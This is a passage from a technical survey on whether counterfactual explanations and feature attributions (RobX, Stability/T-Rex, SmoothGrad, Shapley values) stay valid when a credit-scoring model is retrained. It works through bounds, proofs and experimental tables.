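However, confidence alone could explain the improvement. In a linear model, the logit's slope is the same everywhere, so no region is smoother than another, but SNS would still lower a counterfactual's invalidation rate by increasing its margin. Every gradient in the weighted average equals $w$, so SNS moves the counterfactual straight away from the boundary until it reaches the edge of the ball. With $\|w\|=2$ and a radius of 1.68, the logit rises by about 3.4, which takes a counterfactual from just above 50% confidence to about 97%.

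In deep networks, smoothness may also contribute. A high average along the line can indicate a plateau, so the counterfactuals Black and colleagues found may have low local Lipschitz constants as well as high confidence. They report invalidation rates and costs, but not how confidence or $K$ changed during the search. They also didn't test a search that maximises $p(x')$ alone, from the same starts and within the same radius.

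If that simpler search matched SNS, averaging along the line would have no benefit beyond selecting for confidence. If SNS did better, the advantage could come from smoothness or from the higher probabilities of nearby points, and only a comparison at equal logit margins would isolate smoothness. Hamman and colleagues later made part of this comparison on German Credit by scoring counterfactuals with and without a penalty for variation in the model's output nearby.

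## A stability score with a probabilistic guarantee

SNS improves a counterfactual but doesn't produce a score that the lender can use to decide whether the result is safe enough to issue. Hamman and colleagues proposed such a score, called Stability, and proved that a high enough value gives a probabilistic guarantee about future models. They started from RobX, whose counterfactuals almost never failed in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests.

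### Scoring a neighbourhood in tree ensembles

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* introduced RobX for models such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Counterfactuals for these models are also fragile. On German Credit data, only about 73% of the counterfactuals from two minimum-cost methods remained valid when the model was retrained without one training example.

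The output of a tree ensemble jumps whenever an input crosses one of the trees' splits, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there. RobX therefore measures variation by sampling. It draws 1,000 points from a normal distribution around the candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for features scaled between 0 and 1. The score is the mean of the model's outputs at these points minus the standard deviation of those outputs.

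The second term penalises neighbourhoods that mix very different outputs. If 90% of the points get a probability of 0.95 and the rest get 0.05, the mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the score is 0.59. If every point gets 0.86, the score is 0.86. A candidate passes if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$, which has to be tuned for each dataset (0.65 for HELOC and 0.93 for German Credit). Kostrzewa et al. (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that the score has no intuitive interpretation as a likelihood of staying valid. It also depends on the model being well calibrated, since an overconfident model gives some points scores that are too high.

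RobX comes with a bound for counterfactuals taken directly from the training data. If the outputs of future models at such a point have a standard deviation of at most $V$, the probability that a new model rejects it is at most

$$\frac{V^2}{V^2+(\tau-0.5)^2}$$

With $V=0.05$, this is 10% at the HELOC threshold and 1.3% at the German Credit threshold. But the proof assumes that the average output of future models at the point exceeds the point's score, which is most of what a lender would want to learn from the score.

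One of the paper's experiments tests the simpler alternative of requiring more confidence from the base model. FOCUS, a minimum-cost method, searched for points where the base model's confidence exceeded a threshold higher than 0.5. The base model was trained on half of the training data and the new models on the other half. Realism here is the average score across counterfactuals, with +1 for each one that resembles the data and −1 for each outlier. The local outlier factor identifies outliers by comparing how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.

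| Dataset | Method | Still valid | $\ell_2$ cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | FOCUS, threshold 0.5 | 33.0% | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| HELOC | FOCUS, threshold 0.75 | 99.9% | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| HELOC | FOCUS, then RobX | 99.8% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| German Credit | FOCUS, threshold 0.5 | 65.3% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| German Credit | FOCUS, threshold 0.99 | 98.5% | 1.05 | −0.33 |
| German Credit | FOCUS, then RobX | 100% | 1.05 | 1.00 |

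On HELOC, using confidence alone made the counterfactuals as consistent as RobX did, with smaller changes to the inputs. The clear advantage of RobX was realism, probably because it moves candidates towards real training points.

### From sampled variation to a Lipschitz bound

Neural networks have finite Lipschitz constants, so Hamman and colleagues could replace the standard deviation with a quantity that supports a proof. As before, let $p$ be the base model's probability of the desired class and $p'$ a changed model's. Let $\gamma_0$ be the Lipschitz constant of the probability $p$, unlike $K$, which is for the logit.

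They did not want to assume that retraining moves the weights only slightly, because networks with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions on realistic data. Instead they defined a "naturally-occurring model change" by three conditions on the outputs:

1. At every input, the average of $p'(x)$ over the possible changed models equals $p(x)$.
2. A single constant $\gamma$ bounds the Lipschitz constants of all the changed models.
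3. On the data manifold, $p'(x)$ varies little from one changed model to another.

This excludes changes aimed at a particular counterfactual, which no score can guard against. The Stability of a counterfactual $x$ is then

$$R(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[p(x_i)-\gamma\|x-x_i\|\big]$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are drawn from a normal distribution centred on $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for each feature. The first term rewards confident approval of the surroundings. The second is the most by which any changed model's output could fall between a sampled point and $x$.

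Theorem 1 states that, for a suitable tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr\big(p'(x)\ge R(x)-\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\exp\left(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{8(\gamma_0+\gamma)^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $R(x)-\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, the changed model approves the counterfactual with at least the probability on the right.

The proof starts from the changed model's smoothness. Since $p'$ can fall by at most $\gamma\|x-x_i\|$ between $x_i$ and $x$, averaging over the sample gives

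$$p'(x)\ \ge\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[p'(x_i)-\gamma\|x-x_i\|\big]$$

The lender can't evaluate $p'(x_i)$, so the next step replaces it with $p(x_i)$. The error from doing so is the average gap between the models on the sample,

$$Z=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[p(x_i)-p'(x_i)\big]$$

and the theorem follows if $Z$ is below $\epsilon$. For any one changed model, $Z$ depends only on the random sample. Moving a single sampled point changes it by at most $(\gamma_0+\gamma)/k$ times the distance moved, so a standard inequality for smooth functions of normal variables keeps $Z$ close to its expected value. The expected value is the difference between the two models' average outputs over the whole neighbourhood. The theorem assumes that this difference is below some $\epsilon'$ for every changed model, and that $\epsilon$ is more than $2\epsilon'$.

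### What the probability measures

The theorem's probability covers both the choice of changed model and the choice of sample. In the proof, however, the exponential term bounds the chance that the lender's random points give a misleading average, separately for each changed model. The lender can make this term as small as they like by drawing more points, but doing so provides no information about how retraining behaves.

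The risk from retraining is all in the assumption that the neighbourhood averages nearly agree. With an unlimited sample, the theorem reduces to

$$p'(x)\ \ge\ \text{average of }p\;-\;\gamma\times\text{average distance}\;-\;\epsilon'$$

which is the earlier anchor bound with a whole neighbourhood as the anchor.

Shrinking $\sigma$ shows how much the assumption contributes to the guarantee. The distance penalty and the exponential term both approach zero, which seems to improve the guarantee, but the neighbourhood also shrinks to the counterfactual itself. The assumption then becomes that $p'(x)$ is within $\epsilon'$ of $p(x)$, which would guarantee the decision without any smoothness.

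Training some changed models in advance would measure the risk directly. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* does this with a method called BetaRCE, which counts how many of the retrained models approve a candidate and computes a lower limit on the approval rate. With 32 models, the number Kostrzewa and Zięba used, if all of them approve the candidate, the approval rate among models trained the same way is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. If one rejects it, the limit falls to about 88%. The method requires 32 training runs, but we can use the same models to check every applicant's counterfactual.

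### Is the base model an average model?

Condition 1 assumes that the base model is exactly the average of the changed models. If only the seed differs, the base model is one draw from the same distribution as the others, and a single draw equals the average at every input only if all the models are identical.

The condition is especially doubtful at counterfactuals. At a minimum-cost counterfactual, $p(x)$ is barely above 0.5, so under the condition the changed models' outputs should also average about 0.5. When Hamman and colleagues retrained their HELOC network with new seeds, only 13.5% of the new networks' decisions on such counterfactuals were approvals. For the outputs to average 0.5, the approvals would have to be, on average, more than six times as far above the threshold as the refusals were below it. More likely, the search found quirks of the base network, as PGD probably did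 on the Seizure data.

The theorem doesn't strictly need condition 1, because one can assume directly that the neighbourhood averages nearly agree. The proof does not use condition 3. That condition supports a separate result, which limits the average gap between the models on realistic data.

The assumption of near agreement may be hard to meet. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the neighbourhood averages must differ by less than 0.025 for every changed model. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that changing the seed moved predicted probabilities by 0.036 on average at individual test points. Positive and negative gaps could partly cancel within a neighbourhood, but nearby points probably have similar gaps, and the theorem's condition applies to the worst model as well as the typical one.

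*Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, relaxes this assumption. It lets $\alpha$ bound the variance of the changed models' outputs, averaged over the neighbourhood, and multiplies the original guarantee by $1-\alpha/\epsilon^2$. This factor does describe the risk from retraining. If condition 1 holds, an average gap of 0.036 implies a variance of at least 0.0013, so with $\epsilon=0.05$ the factor is at most 0.48. However, because $\epsilon$ must be more than twice the permitted gap, combining the paper's intermediate results directly gives $1-4\alpha/\epsilon^2$ instead, which is negative here and so provides no guarantee.

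### What a guaranteed pass would take

The experiments used $k=1000$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$. Suppose both Lipschitz constants are 1, which corresponds to a logit slope of 4 at the decision boundary, and let $\epsilon=0.05$. The exponent is

$$\frac{-1000\times0.05^2}{8\times(1+1)^2\times0.01}=-7.8$$

so the failure probability is about 0.0004.

The distance penalty is the obstacle. A normal sample in $d$ dimensions lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, because small deviations in many features add up. The Cardiotocography data has 21 features, which puts the average sampled point 0.45 away. To guarantee approval, the average output over the neighbourhood must be at least

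$$0.5+0.05+0.45=1.00$$

Since a probability can't exceed 1, practically no counterfactual can pass. On HELOC, which has 40 features, the penalty is 0.63 and none can pass. Smoother models would make passing easier. If both constants were 0.5, an average output of 0.78 would be enough on Cardiotocography.

The penalty is this large because it assumes that the output falls at the maximum rate in every direction. But in a space with many features, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If $p$ were linear with slope 1 near the counterfactual, its output at the sampled points would differ from its output at the centre by only 0.08 on average, while the penalty allows for 0.45.

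The lender must also know $\gamma$, which has to hold for models that don't exist yet. Hamman and colleagues consider a common bound more plausible if all the models have similar architectures, and suggest regularisation to keep it small. Sampling tends to underestimate Lipschitz constants, so an estimated $\gamma$ can be too low, which makes Stability too high. The lender might then issue a counterfactual that the theorem doesn't cover.

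A larger sample is not a practical remedy. The extended paper proves a lower bound on the sample size needed to estimate Stability accurately for every model in a broad class. For a fixed number of features $d$, the bound is proportional to the permitted curvature raised to the power $d$, so with 21 features, doubling the curvature multiplies the bound by about two million.

### The score used in practice

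For their experiments, Hamman and colleagues replaced the unknown $\gamma\|x-x_i\|$ with the difference in the base model's output:

$$\hat R(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[p(x_i)-|p(x)-p(x_i)|\big]$$

Unlike Stability, this relaxed score needs no Lipschitz constant and takes only a thousand evaluations of the base model. However, it has no guarantee, because it replaces the Lipschitz term, which limited how far any changed model's output could fall, with a term that only measures how much the current model's output varies.

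A little algebra makes the relaxed score easier to interpret. A sampled point with a higher output than the candidate contributes exactly $p(x)$, and one with a lower output contributes $p(x)$ minus twice the shortfall. Therefore

$$\hat R(x)=p(x)-2\times\text{average shortfall}$$

where points above $p(x)$ count as a shortfall of zero. For example, if the candidate has 90% confidence and the neighbours fall short by 0.03 on average, the score is 0.84. The score can never exceed the candidate's own confidence, so a threshold of 0.9 requires at least 90% confidence before variation is considered at all.

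Confidence also raises the score indirectly, because the probability varies less where the model is more confident.

### T-Rex

T-Rex:I starts from a counterfactual found by any other method and computes $\hat R$. If the score is below $\tau$, it moves the candidate in the direction that raises the score fastest, recomputes the score, and repeats until the score reaches $\tau$ or it hits the step limit. Because the score uses a neighbourhood of the candidate instead of a line from the all-zeros input, it doesn't depend on where the engineer puts the zero point. The threshold also lets T-Rex:I stop early, and SNS has no equivalent.

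T-Rex:NN returns only real data points. It checks the approved training examples in order, starting with the nearest to the applicant, and returns the first one whose score reaches $\tau$. If none of the examples it checks reaches $\tau$, it returns nothing.

Hamman and colleagues tested both methods on networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. For each dataset they trained 50 new networks with different seeds, and another 50 with different seeds and 1% of the training data removed. The table gives the results for the first 50, where only the seed changed. Each cell contains the percentage still valid, the average $\ell_2$ cost and the realism score.

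| Dataset | Minimum cost | T-Rex:I | SNS | Nearest approved example | T-Rex:NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 13.5 / 0.11 / 0.75 | 98.5 / 0.29 / 0.68 | 97.9 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 51.1 / 0.56 / 0.80 | 84.0 / 0.77 / 0.92 |
| German Credit | 26.6 / 0.48 / 0.81 | 99.2 / 1.20 / 0.75 | 99.9 / 1.44 / 0.68 | 95.3 / 2.50 / 1.00 | 100 / 3.04 / 1.00 |
| Cardiotocography | 19.7 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 100 / 0.42 / 0.94 | 100 / 1.07 / −1.00 | 70.5 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 100 / 1.00 / −0.33 |
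| Taiwanese Credit | 21.1 / 2.84 / −0.68 | 96.8 / 3.06 / 0.40 | 96.7 / 3.10 / 0.43 | 53.5 / 2.18 / 0.84 | 98.8 / 3.54 / 0.86 |
| Adult (census income) | 50.0 / 0.18 / 0.09 | 98.2 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 97.9 / 0.37 / −0.22 | 81.0 / 1.21 / 0.91 | 99.2 / 1.59 / 0.85 |

T-Rex:I and SNS were almost equally consistent on every dataset, and removing 1% of the data made little difference. T-Rex:I's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs throughout, most clearly on Cardiotocography, where SNS produced only outliers. The smaller distances may be due more to the stopping rule than to a better measure of smoothness. The threshold was chosen to give high validity, so if that choice relied on the same 50 networks as the test, the results for T-Rex are somewhat optimistic.

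The original SNS experiment, in which the average distance to the counterfactual rose from 0.11 to 1.71, left open whether so much distance was needed. Most of it was probably unnecessary, since SNS reached 97.9% validity in the HELOC row at a distance of only 0.31.

Two other results look odd. On Taiwanese Credit, the "minimum-cost" counterfactuals were further away than the nearest approved training examples, so that search cannot have found the true minimum. On Cardiotocography, T-Rex:NN returned real patients' records, but about two thirds of them counted as outliers. A strict threshold may have left only extreme examples.

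In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) tested T-Rex independently and by a stricter standard, under which a counterfactual passes only if every network in a test set classifies it as approved. With retrained networks, 83% of T-Rex's data-supported counterfactuals passed on the FICO data (the source of HELOC) and 99% passed on German Credit. When the test networks instead came from adversarial changes to the base network's weights, 0% passed on FICO and 99% on German Credit. A threshold that works for one dataset or one kind of change may therefore fail for another.

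### Does variability add anything to confidence?

The most direct evidence on whether smoothness matters is an ablation by Hamman and colleagues on German Credit. They compared the base model's confidence $p(x)$, the mean output over the neighbourhood, and the full relaxed score, which subtracts variability from that mean. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals still valid under new seeds, with the average cost in brackets.

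| $\tau$ | Confidence, $\ell_2$ | Mean, $\ell_2$ | Full score, $\ell_2$ | Confidence, $\ell_1$ | Mean, $\ell_1$ | Full score, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.6 (0.54) | 37.3 (0.57) | 52.0 (0.65) | 57.0 (1.12) | 57.4 (2.06) | 66.9 (2.33) |
| 0.6 | 38.9 (0.56) | 43.0 (0.58) | 61.7 (0.68) | 61.7 (1.48) | 62.5 (2.11) | 72.9 (2.40) |
| 0.7 | 42.8 (0.63) | 51.8 (0.67) | 67.0 (0.76) | 61.3 (1.73) | 63.7 (2.61) | 72.6 (2.90) |
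| 0.8 | 61.0 (0.68) | 73.3 (0.74) | 84.2 (0.82) | 74.4 (1.69) | 79.0 (2.50) | 86.0 (2.77) |
| 0.9 | 71.0 (0.76) | 82.7 (0.83) | 89.0 (0.91) | 79.5 (2.24) | 84.8 (3.01) | 89.6 (3.30) |

At every threshold, the full score does better than the mean, which does better than confidence. For $\ell_2$ counterfactuals, adding the variability term raises validity by 6 to 19 percentage points. Realism hardly differs between the three measures.

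But the same threshold is harder to pass on the full score. Since $\hat R$ is never higher than $p(x)$ or the neighbourhood mean, any counterfactual that passes on the full score also passes on the other two measures. In a linear model whose logit has slope 4, a counterfactual needs 90% confidence to pass a threshold of 0.9 on $p(x)$, about 91% on the neighbourhood mean and about 93% on the full score. The full score would therefore produce more consistent counterfactuals in this model, even though no region is smoother than any other.

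The costs in the table reflect this. The full score's counterfactuals are the most distant at every threshold, and comparing the measures at similar costs removes most of their advantage:

| Cost | Confidence alone | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 0.68 | 61.0% ($\tau=0.8$) | 61.7% ($\tau=0.6$) |
| $\ell_2$, 0.76 | 71.0% ($\tau=0.9$) | 67.0% ($\tau=0.7$) |
| $\ell_1$, about 2.3 | 79.5% ($\tau=0.9$) | 66.9% ($\tau=0.5$) |

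At an $\ell_2$ cost of about 0.82, the full score does slightly better than the neighbourhood mean, 84.2% against 82.7%. A lender who only raised the confidence threshold would have got about as much consistency at the same cost.

These comparisons are rough because they use results from different thresholds, possibly from different runs. All three $\ell_1$ costs fall when $\tau$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although a stricter test on the same applicants and network should normally raise them. The ablation also covers only one dataset, and counterfactuals with the same cost can differ in confidence. At a cost of 0.68, the counterfactuals chosen by the full score may have been less confident than those chosen by confidence alone, and survived as often because the network was smoother around them. The published results don't include each counterfactual's confidence, so we can't check this.

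## Why models that decide alike can have different attributions

Whether a counterfactual survives retraining depends only on its logit, but saliency scores depend on the gradient. Two models can therefore approve an applicant with the same confidence but have saliency scores that attribute the approval to different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call this "decision-basis multiplicity" in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They look for it by comparing attributions only where two models predict the same class.

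### Identical decisions, opposite gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson proved that the disagreement can be total. Take any binary classifier and any continuous, bounded, piecewise differentiable function $g$, which need not have anything to do with the task. According to their Theorem 3.1, there is another classifier that makes exactly the same decisions as the first but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in a thin strip along the decision boundary. The strip can be as thin as one likes. (As printed, the theorem promises one classifier for all widths, whereas the proof builds a different one for each width. Choosing the width first fixes this.)

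The proof adds a constant to $g$ on the approved side to make it positive there, and subtracts one on the refused side to make it negative. These constants don't change the gradient of $g$. The two shifted pieces don't meet, so inside the strip the proof scales them down to zero at the boundary.

A one-dimensional case shows how little this takes. Suppose a lender looks only at income $x$, standardised and limited to values between −3 and 3, and the base model is $f(x)=x$. Choose $g(x)=-x$, which has the opposite gradient. Shifting by 3.1 gives $3.1-x$ for approved applicants, which is never below 0.1, and $-3.1-x$ for refused ones, which is never above −0.1. With a strip of 0.05 on each side and a straight line to join the pieces, the changed model is

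$$f'(x)=62\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.05)-62\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)-0.1$$

The changed model is an ordinary ReLU network with three hidden neurons. It makes the same decision as the base model for every applicant. But income has a saliency score of 1 in the base model and −1 in the changed model, except in a strip that covers less than 2% of the income range.

Requiring a small local Lipschitz constant $K$ does not rule out the changed model, even though the model has a slope of 61 in the strip. Dividing its logit by 61 reduces $K$ to 1, the same as in the base model, without changing any decision or the sign of any score outside the strip.

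The theorem keeps the decisions fixed but not the probabilities. At an income of 3, the base model is 95% confident and the changed model 52%. At an income of 0.05, these figures are roughly reversed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson argue that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar loss. This holds if loss is measured by accuracy, but the usual training loss depends on the probabilities, and if higher earners repay more reliably, training would penalise the changed model heavily. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether training produces such pairs. Less extreme disagreement certainly occurs. In Black, Leino and Fredrikson's experiments on German Credit, retrained networks shared on average fewer than two of their top five features.

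### When the outputs agree too

An obvious repair is to require that the two models also give nearly the same output. This rules out the construction above, but not a small ripple:

$$f'(x)=x+0.01\,\sin(200x)$$

The logits now differ by at most 0.01 and the probabilities by at most 0.0025, and every decision is still the same. The slope of the changed model is $1+2\cos(200x)$, which ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative for a third of all incomes, so the saliency score for those applicants has changed sign. If one standard deviation of income is £15,000, the slope goes from one extreme to the other over about £240.

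A small $K$ doesn't help much here either. The gap between the two models' gradients is at most $K+K'$, which is $1+3=4$ in this example, but the gradients can point in exactly opposite directions however small $K$ and $K'$ are. This bound also doesn't depend on how close the outputs are. Dividing the ripple's amplitude by 100 and multiplying its frequency by 100 brings the models 100 times closer together but doesn't change the range of slopes. The earlier bound $K\Delta$ does shrink as the models converge, but it only covers changes to the top layer.

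### Adding a limit on curvature

The ripple is possible because its slope changes so fast. If two models have limited curvature and close outputs, their gradients must also be close.

Let $D=f-f'$. Suppose that $|D|\le\varepsilon$ on a ball around $x$, and that the gradient of $D$ is $L$-Lipschitz there. Let $G=\|\nabla D(x)\|$ be the gap between the two models' gradients at $x$, and let $u$ be the direction in which $D$ rises fastest. Along $u$, the slope of $D$ starts at $G$ and can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so a step of length $t$ raises $D$ by at least $tG-\tfrac12Lt^2$. A step of the same length backwards lowers $D$ by at least as much. Since $D$ stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$,

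$$2tG-Lt^2\ \le\ D(x+tu)-D(x-tu)\ \le\ 2\varepsilon$$

and therefore

$$G\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{t}+\frac{Lt}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$. If the ball is at least that large,

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f'(x)\|\ \le\ \sqrt{2\varepsilon L}$$

Edmund Landau proved an inequality of this kind for functions of one variable in 1913, and *C^0-rigidity of the double Poisson bracket* (2008) proves a closely related inequality in a few lines.

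With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=2$, the gradients at a point differ by at most 0.2, provided the outputs agree to within $\varepsilon$ at all inputs up to 0.1 away. No smaller bound would be correct, because the difference $D(t)=0.2t-t^2$ starts with slope 0.2, has curvature 2 and peaks at exactly 0.01 when $t=0.1$. For the ripple, $L$ is 400 and the bound is 2.8, so the actual gradient gap of 2 is within the bound.

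Suppose the base model's gradient is 0.5 for income and 0.1 for savings, and a related model's gradient is a straight-line distance of 0.2 away. The related model's income score is then at least 0.3. Income also still ranks ahead of savings, because reversing their order would require a distance of at least 0.28. But the savings score could become negative, falling as low as −0.1.

Because of the square root, halving the allowed gap between gradients requires outputs four times as close. Real retraining leaves the models' outputs much further apart than 0.01. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured an average change of 0.036 in predicted probabilities under new seeds. Even if that were the maximum on the ball, $L=2$ would allow the gradients of the probability to differ by 0.38. A logit with slope 1 gives the probability a slope of at most 0.25, so the bound would rule out a reversal only if $L$ were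 below about 0.87.

$L$ is at most the sum of the two models' curvatures, so the lender again needs to assume something about a model that doesn't exist yet. The training procedure gives some reason to expect moderate curvature. In a single-layer model $H(w^\top x)$, the curvature is at most $\|w\|^2$ times the largest second derivative of $H$, so smaller weights and smoother activations both lower this bound. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that the same two factors govern how much saliency and integrated gradients change when the input changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, reduces input curvature as a side effect. Neither paper's result compares separately trained models, but both concern the curvature that appears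 in the bound on $L$.

### Networks whose gradients jump

Plain ReLU networks fall outside this result, because no finite $L$ exists on a ball that crosses a border between linear regions.

A small shift in the border where the gradient changes can also produce a large gap between attributions. In the original toy network, income stops mattering at $x_1=2$, where the gradient jumps from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. Suppose retraining moves this border to 2.02, which is £300 higher, and changes nothing else. The two models' logits never differ by more than 0.02, but an applicant with an income of 2.01 now has an income score of 1 instead of 0.

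One border affects few applicants, but a deep network has many borders. Standard training objectives also don't constrain the input gradients, which "shatter toward white noise as depth grows", according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026).

The inequality above still limits how much the gradients can differ for an applicant far from any border. If a ball of radius $r$ lies inside one linear region of each network, then $L=0$ on it and the inequality becomes $G\le\varepsilon/r$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $r=0.1$, the gradients differ by at most 0.1. Wang and colleagues point to a training method called MMR, which makes such balls larger by pushing the borders away from the training points.

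### Smoothing the gradient

One way to give a network finite curvature is to replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, follows the ReLU closely when $\beta$ is large but rounds off the kink at zero. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. For a whole softplus network, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) proves that the direction of the gradient changes by at most $\beta C$ per unit of distance along a surface of constant output, where $C$ depends on the weights. The proof requires that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero.

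One proposal is to keep the ReLU network for decisions and switch to softplus only to compute the explanation. This takes no more computation than ordinary saliency, but the explanation then describes a slightly different function from the one that made the decision. At the kink, a softplus neuron differs from a ReLU neuron by $0.69/\beta$, and the recommended $\beta$ is about one.

SmoothGrad takes a different route and averages the gradient over random noise added to the input:

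$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2I)}\big[\nabla f(z)\big]$$

For a network with a single ReLU neuron, Dombrowski and colleagues show that averaging the gradient over suitably shaped noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. For networks of any depth, Wang and colleagues show that SmoothGrad is the ordinary gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each input is the original model's average output under Gaussian noise around that input. If the original outputs lie between $-F$ and $F$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the curvature of the smoothed model is at most $2F/\sigma^2$.

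The result also applies to the difference between two models, even if both are ReLU networks. If their outputs differ by at most 0.01 everywhere and $\sigma=0.1$, the blurred difference has a curvature of at most $2\times0.01/0.01=2$. The gap is then at most 0.2, as in the earlier example.

An identity from the same proof gives a better bound and needs no curvature at all. It expresses SmoothGrad through outputs alone:

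$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-x)\,f(z)\big]$$

Apply this to $f-f'$, which is never larger than $\varepsilon$. In any one direction, the noise $z-x$ has an average size of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the two models' SmoothGrad scores differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\ \approx\ 0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

or 0.08 in the example. Both repairs work on the applicant with an income of 2.01 and, say, savings of 1:

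| Income score | Border at 2.00 | Border at 2.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.460 | 0.540 |

SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50 noisy copies. With 50 copies, the sampling error of an income score in the last row has a standard deviation of about 0.07, nearly as large as the change that retraining caused.

The identity also limits the SmoothGrad scores to $0.8F/\sigma$, so for a bounded output such as a probability, a large $\sigma$ shrinks the scores along with the gap between the models' scores. Adding more noise therefore may not make the ranking of the features, which most readers of an explanation look at, any more consistent.

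### Attributions that don't use gradients

Shapley values belong to a family of removal-based attributions, which compare the model's output with and without a feature instead of using gradients. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time from the full input. Shapley and Banzhaf values also remove features in combination, but the two weight the combinations differently.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for all three of these methods, with $d$ features,

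$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|\ \le\ 2\sqrt d\;\max_z|f(z)-f'(z)|$$

where $\phi$ is the list of scores. The reason is simple. Each score is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without. If no output moves by more than $\varepsilon$, no difference moves by more than $2\varepsilon$, and neither does the average. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from combining $d$ scores into one distance. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 features, each score changes by at most 0.02 and the whole list by at most 0.09.

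Neither $K$ nor $L$ appears in this bound. To see the difference that makes, let the base model be $f=x_1+x_2$ and add a ripple that depends on the gap between income and savings:

$$f'(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+0.01\,\sin\big(200(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

For an applicant at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, the scores for income and savings are:

| Method | Base model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
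| Integrated gradients | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| Shapley values | 1, 1 | 0.99, 1.01 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Income equals savings everywhere on that line, so the ripple's slope is the same at every point and averaging doesn't cancel it. The scores must still add up to 2, so only the split between the features has changed. The Shapley values use only the outputs at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the ripple changes each of these by at most 0.01.

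The choice of attribution method would matter less if the model had little curvature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers attributions that add up to the change in output from the baseline and meet two other standard conditions. Each equals the gradient multiplied by the input, plus a remainder that the paper bounds using the largest norm of the Hessian.

Lin and colleagues' guarantee limits how much the scores can change, but even small changes can reorder the features. If each score can move by 0.02, two features whose scores are less than 0.04 apart may swap places. The guarantee also assumes exact calculation, which is rarely practical because even 20 features have about a million subsets. SHAP software therefore estimates the scores from random samples and fills in removed features from a random set of background records. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*,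 Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on a single trained transformer for tabular data, changing only the background sample. On a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs, even though the distances between the score lists were small by their reference standard. A lender could therefore see different reasons after retraining a model, even if the difference came entirely from SHAP's random sampling.

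### Inputs that no applicant has

All of these bounds require the two models to agree on unrealistic inputs as well as realistic applicants. The curvature bound requires agreement throughout a ball around $x$, the SmoothGrad bound requires it at every point the noise might reach, and the bound for Shapley values with a baseline requires it on mixtures, such as this applicant's income combined with someone else's savings. Training only pushes models to agree where there are data, so they may disagree on the unrealistic inputs.

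The earlier pair of linear models is an extreme case. Let $f=2x_1$ use only income and $f'=2x_2$ use only savings, with income always equal to savings in the data. Their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, although neither model has any curvature. For an applicant at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are also $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, because at each of the mixtures $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ one model outputs 2 and the other outputs 0.

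Lin and colleagues quantify the risk for removal-based methods. Let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in input lands where the models agree to within $\varepsilon$, and let $B$ be the largest possible output. The averaged output with some features removed then changes by at most

$$\varepsilon Q+2B(1-Q)$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$, the limit is 0.01 if every filled-in input is in that region and 0.21 if 10% of them are outside it.

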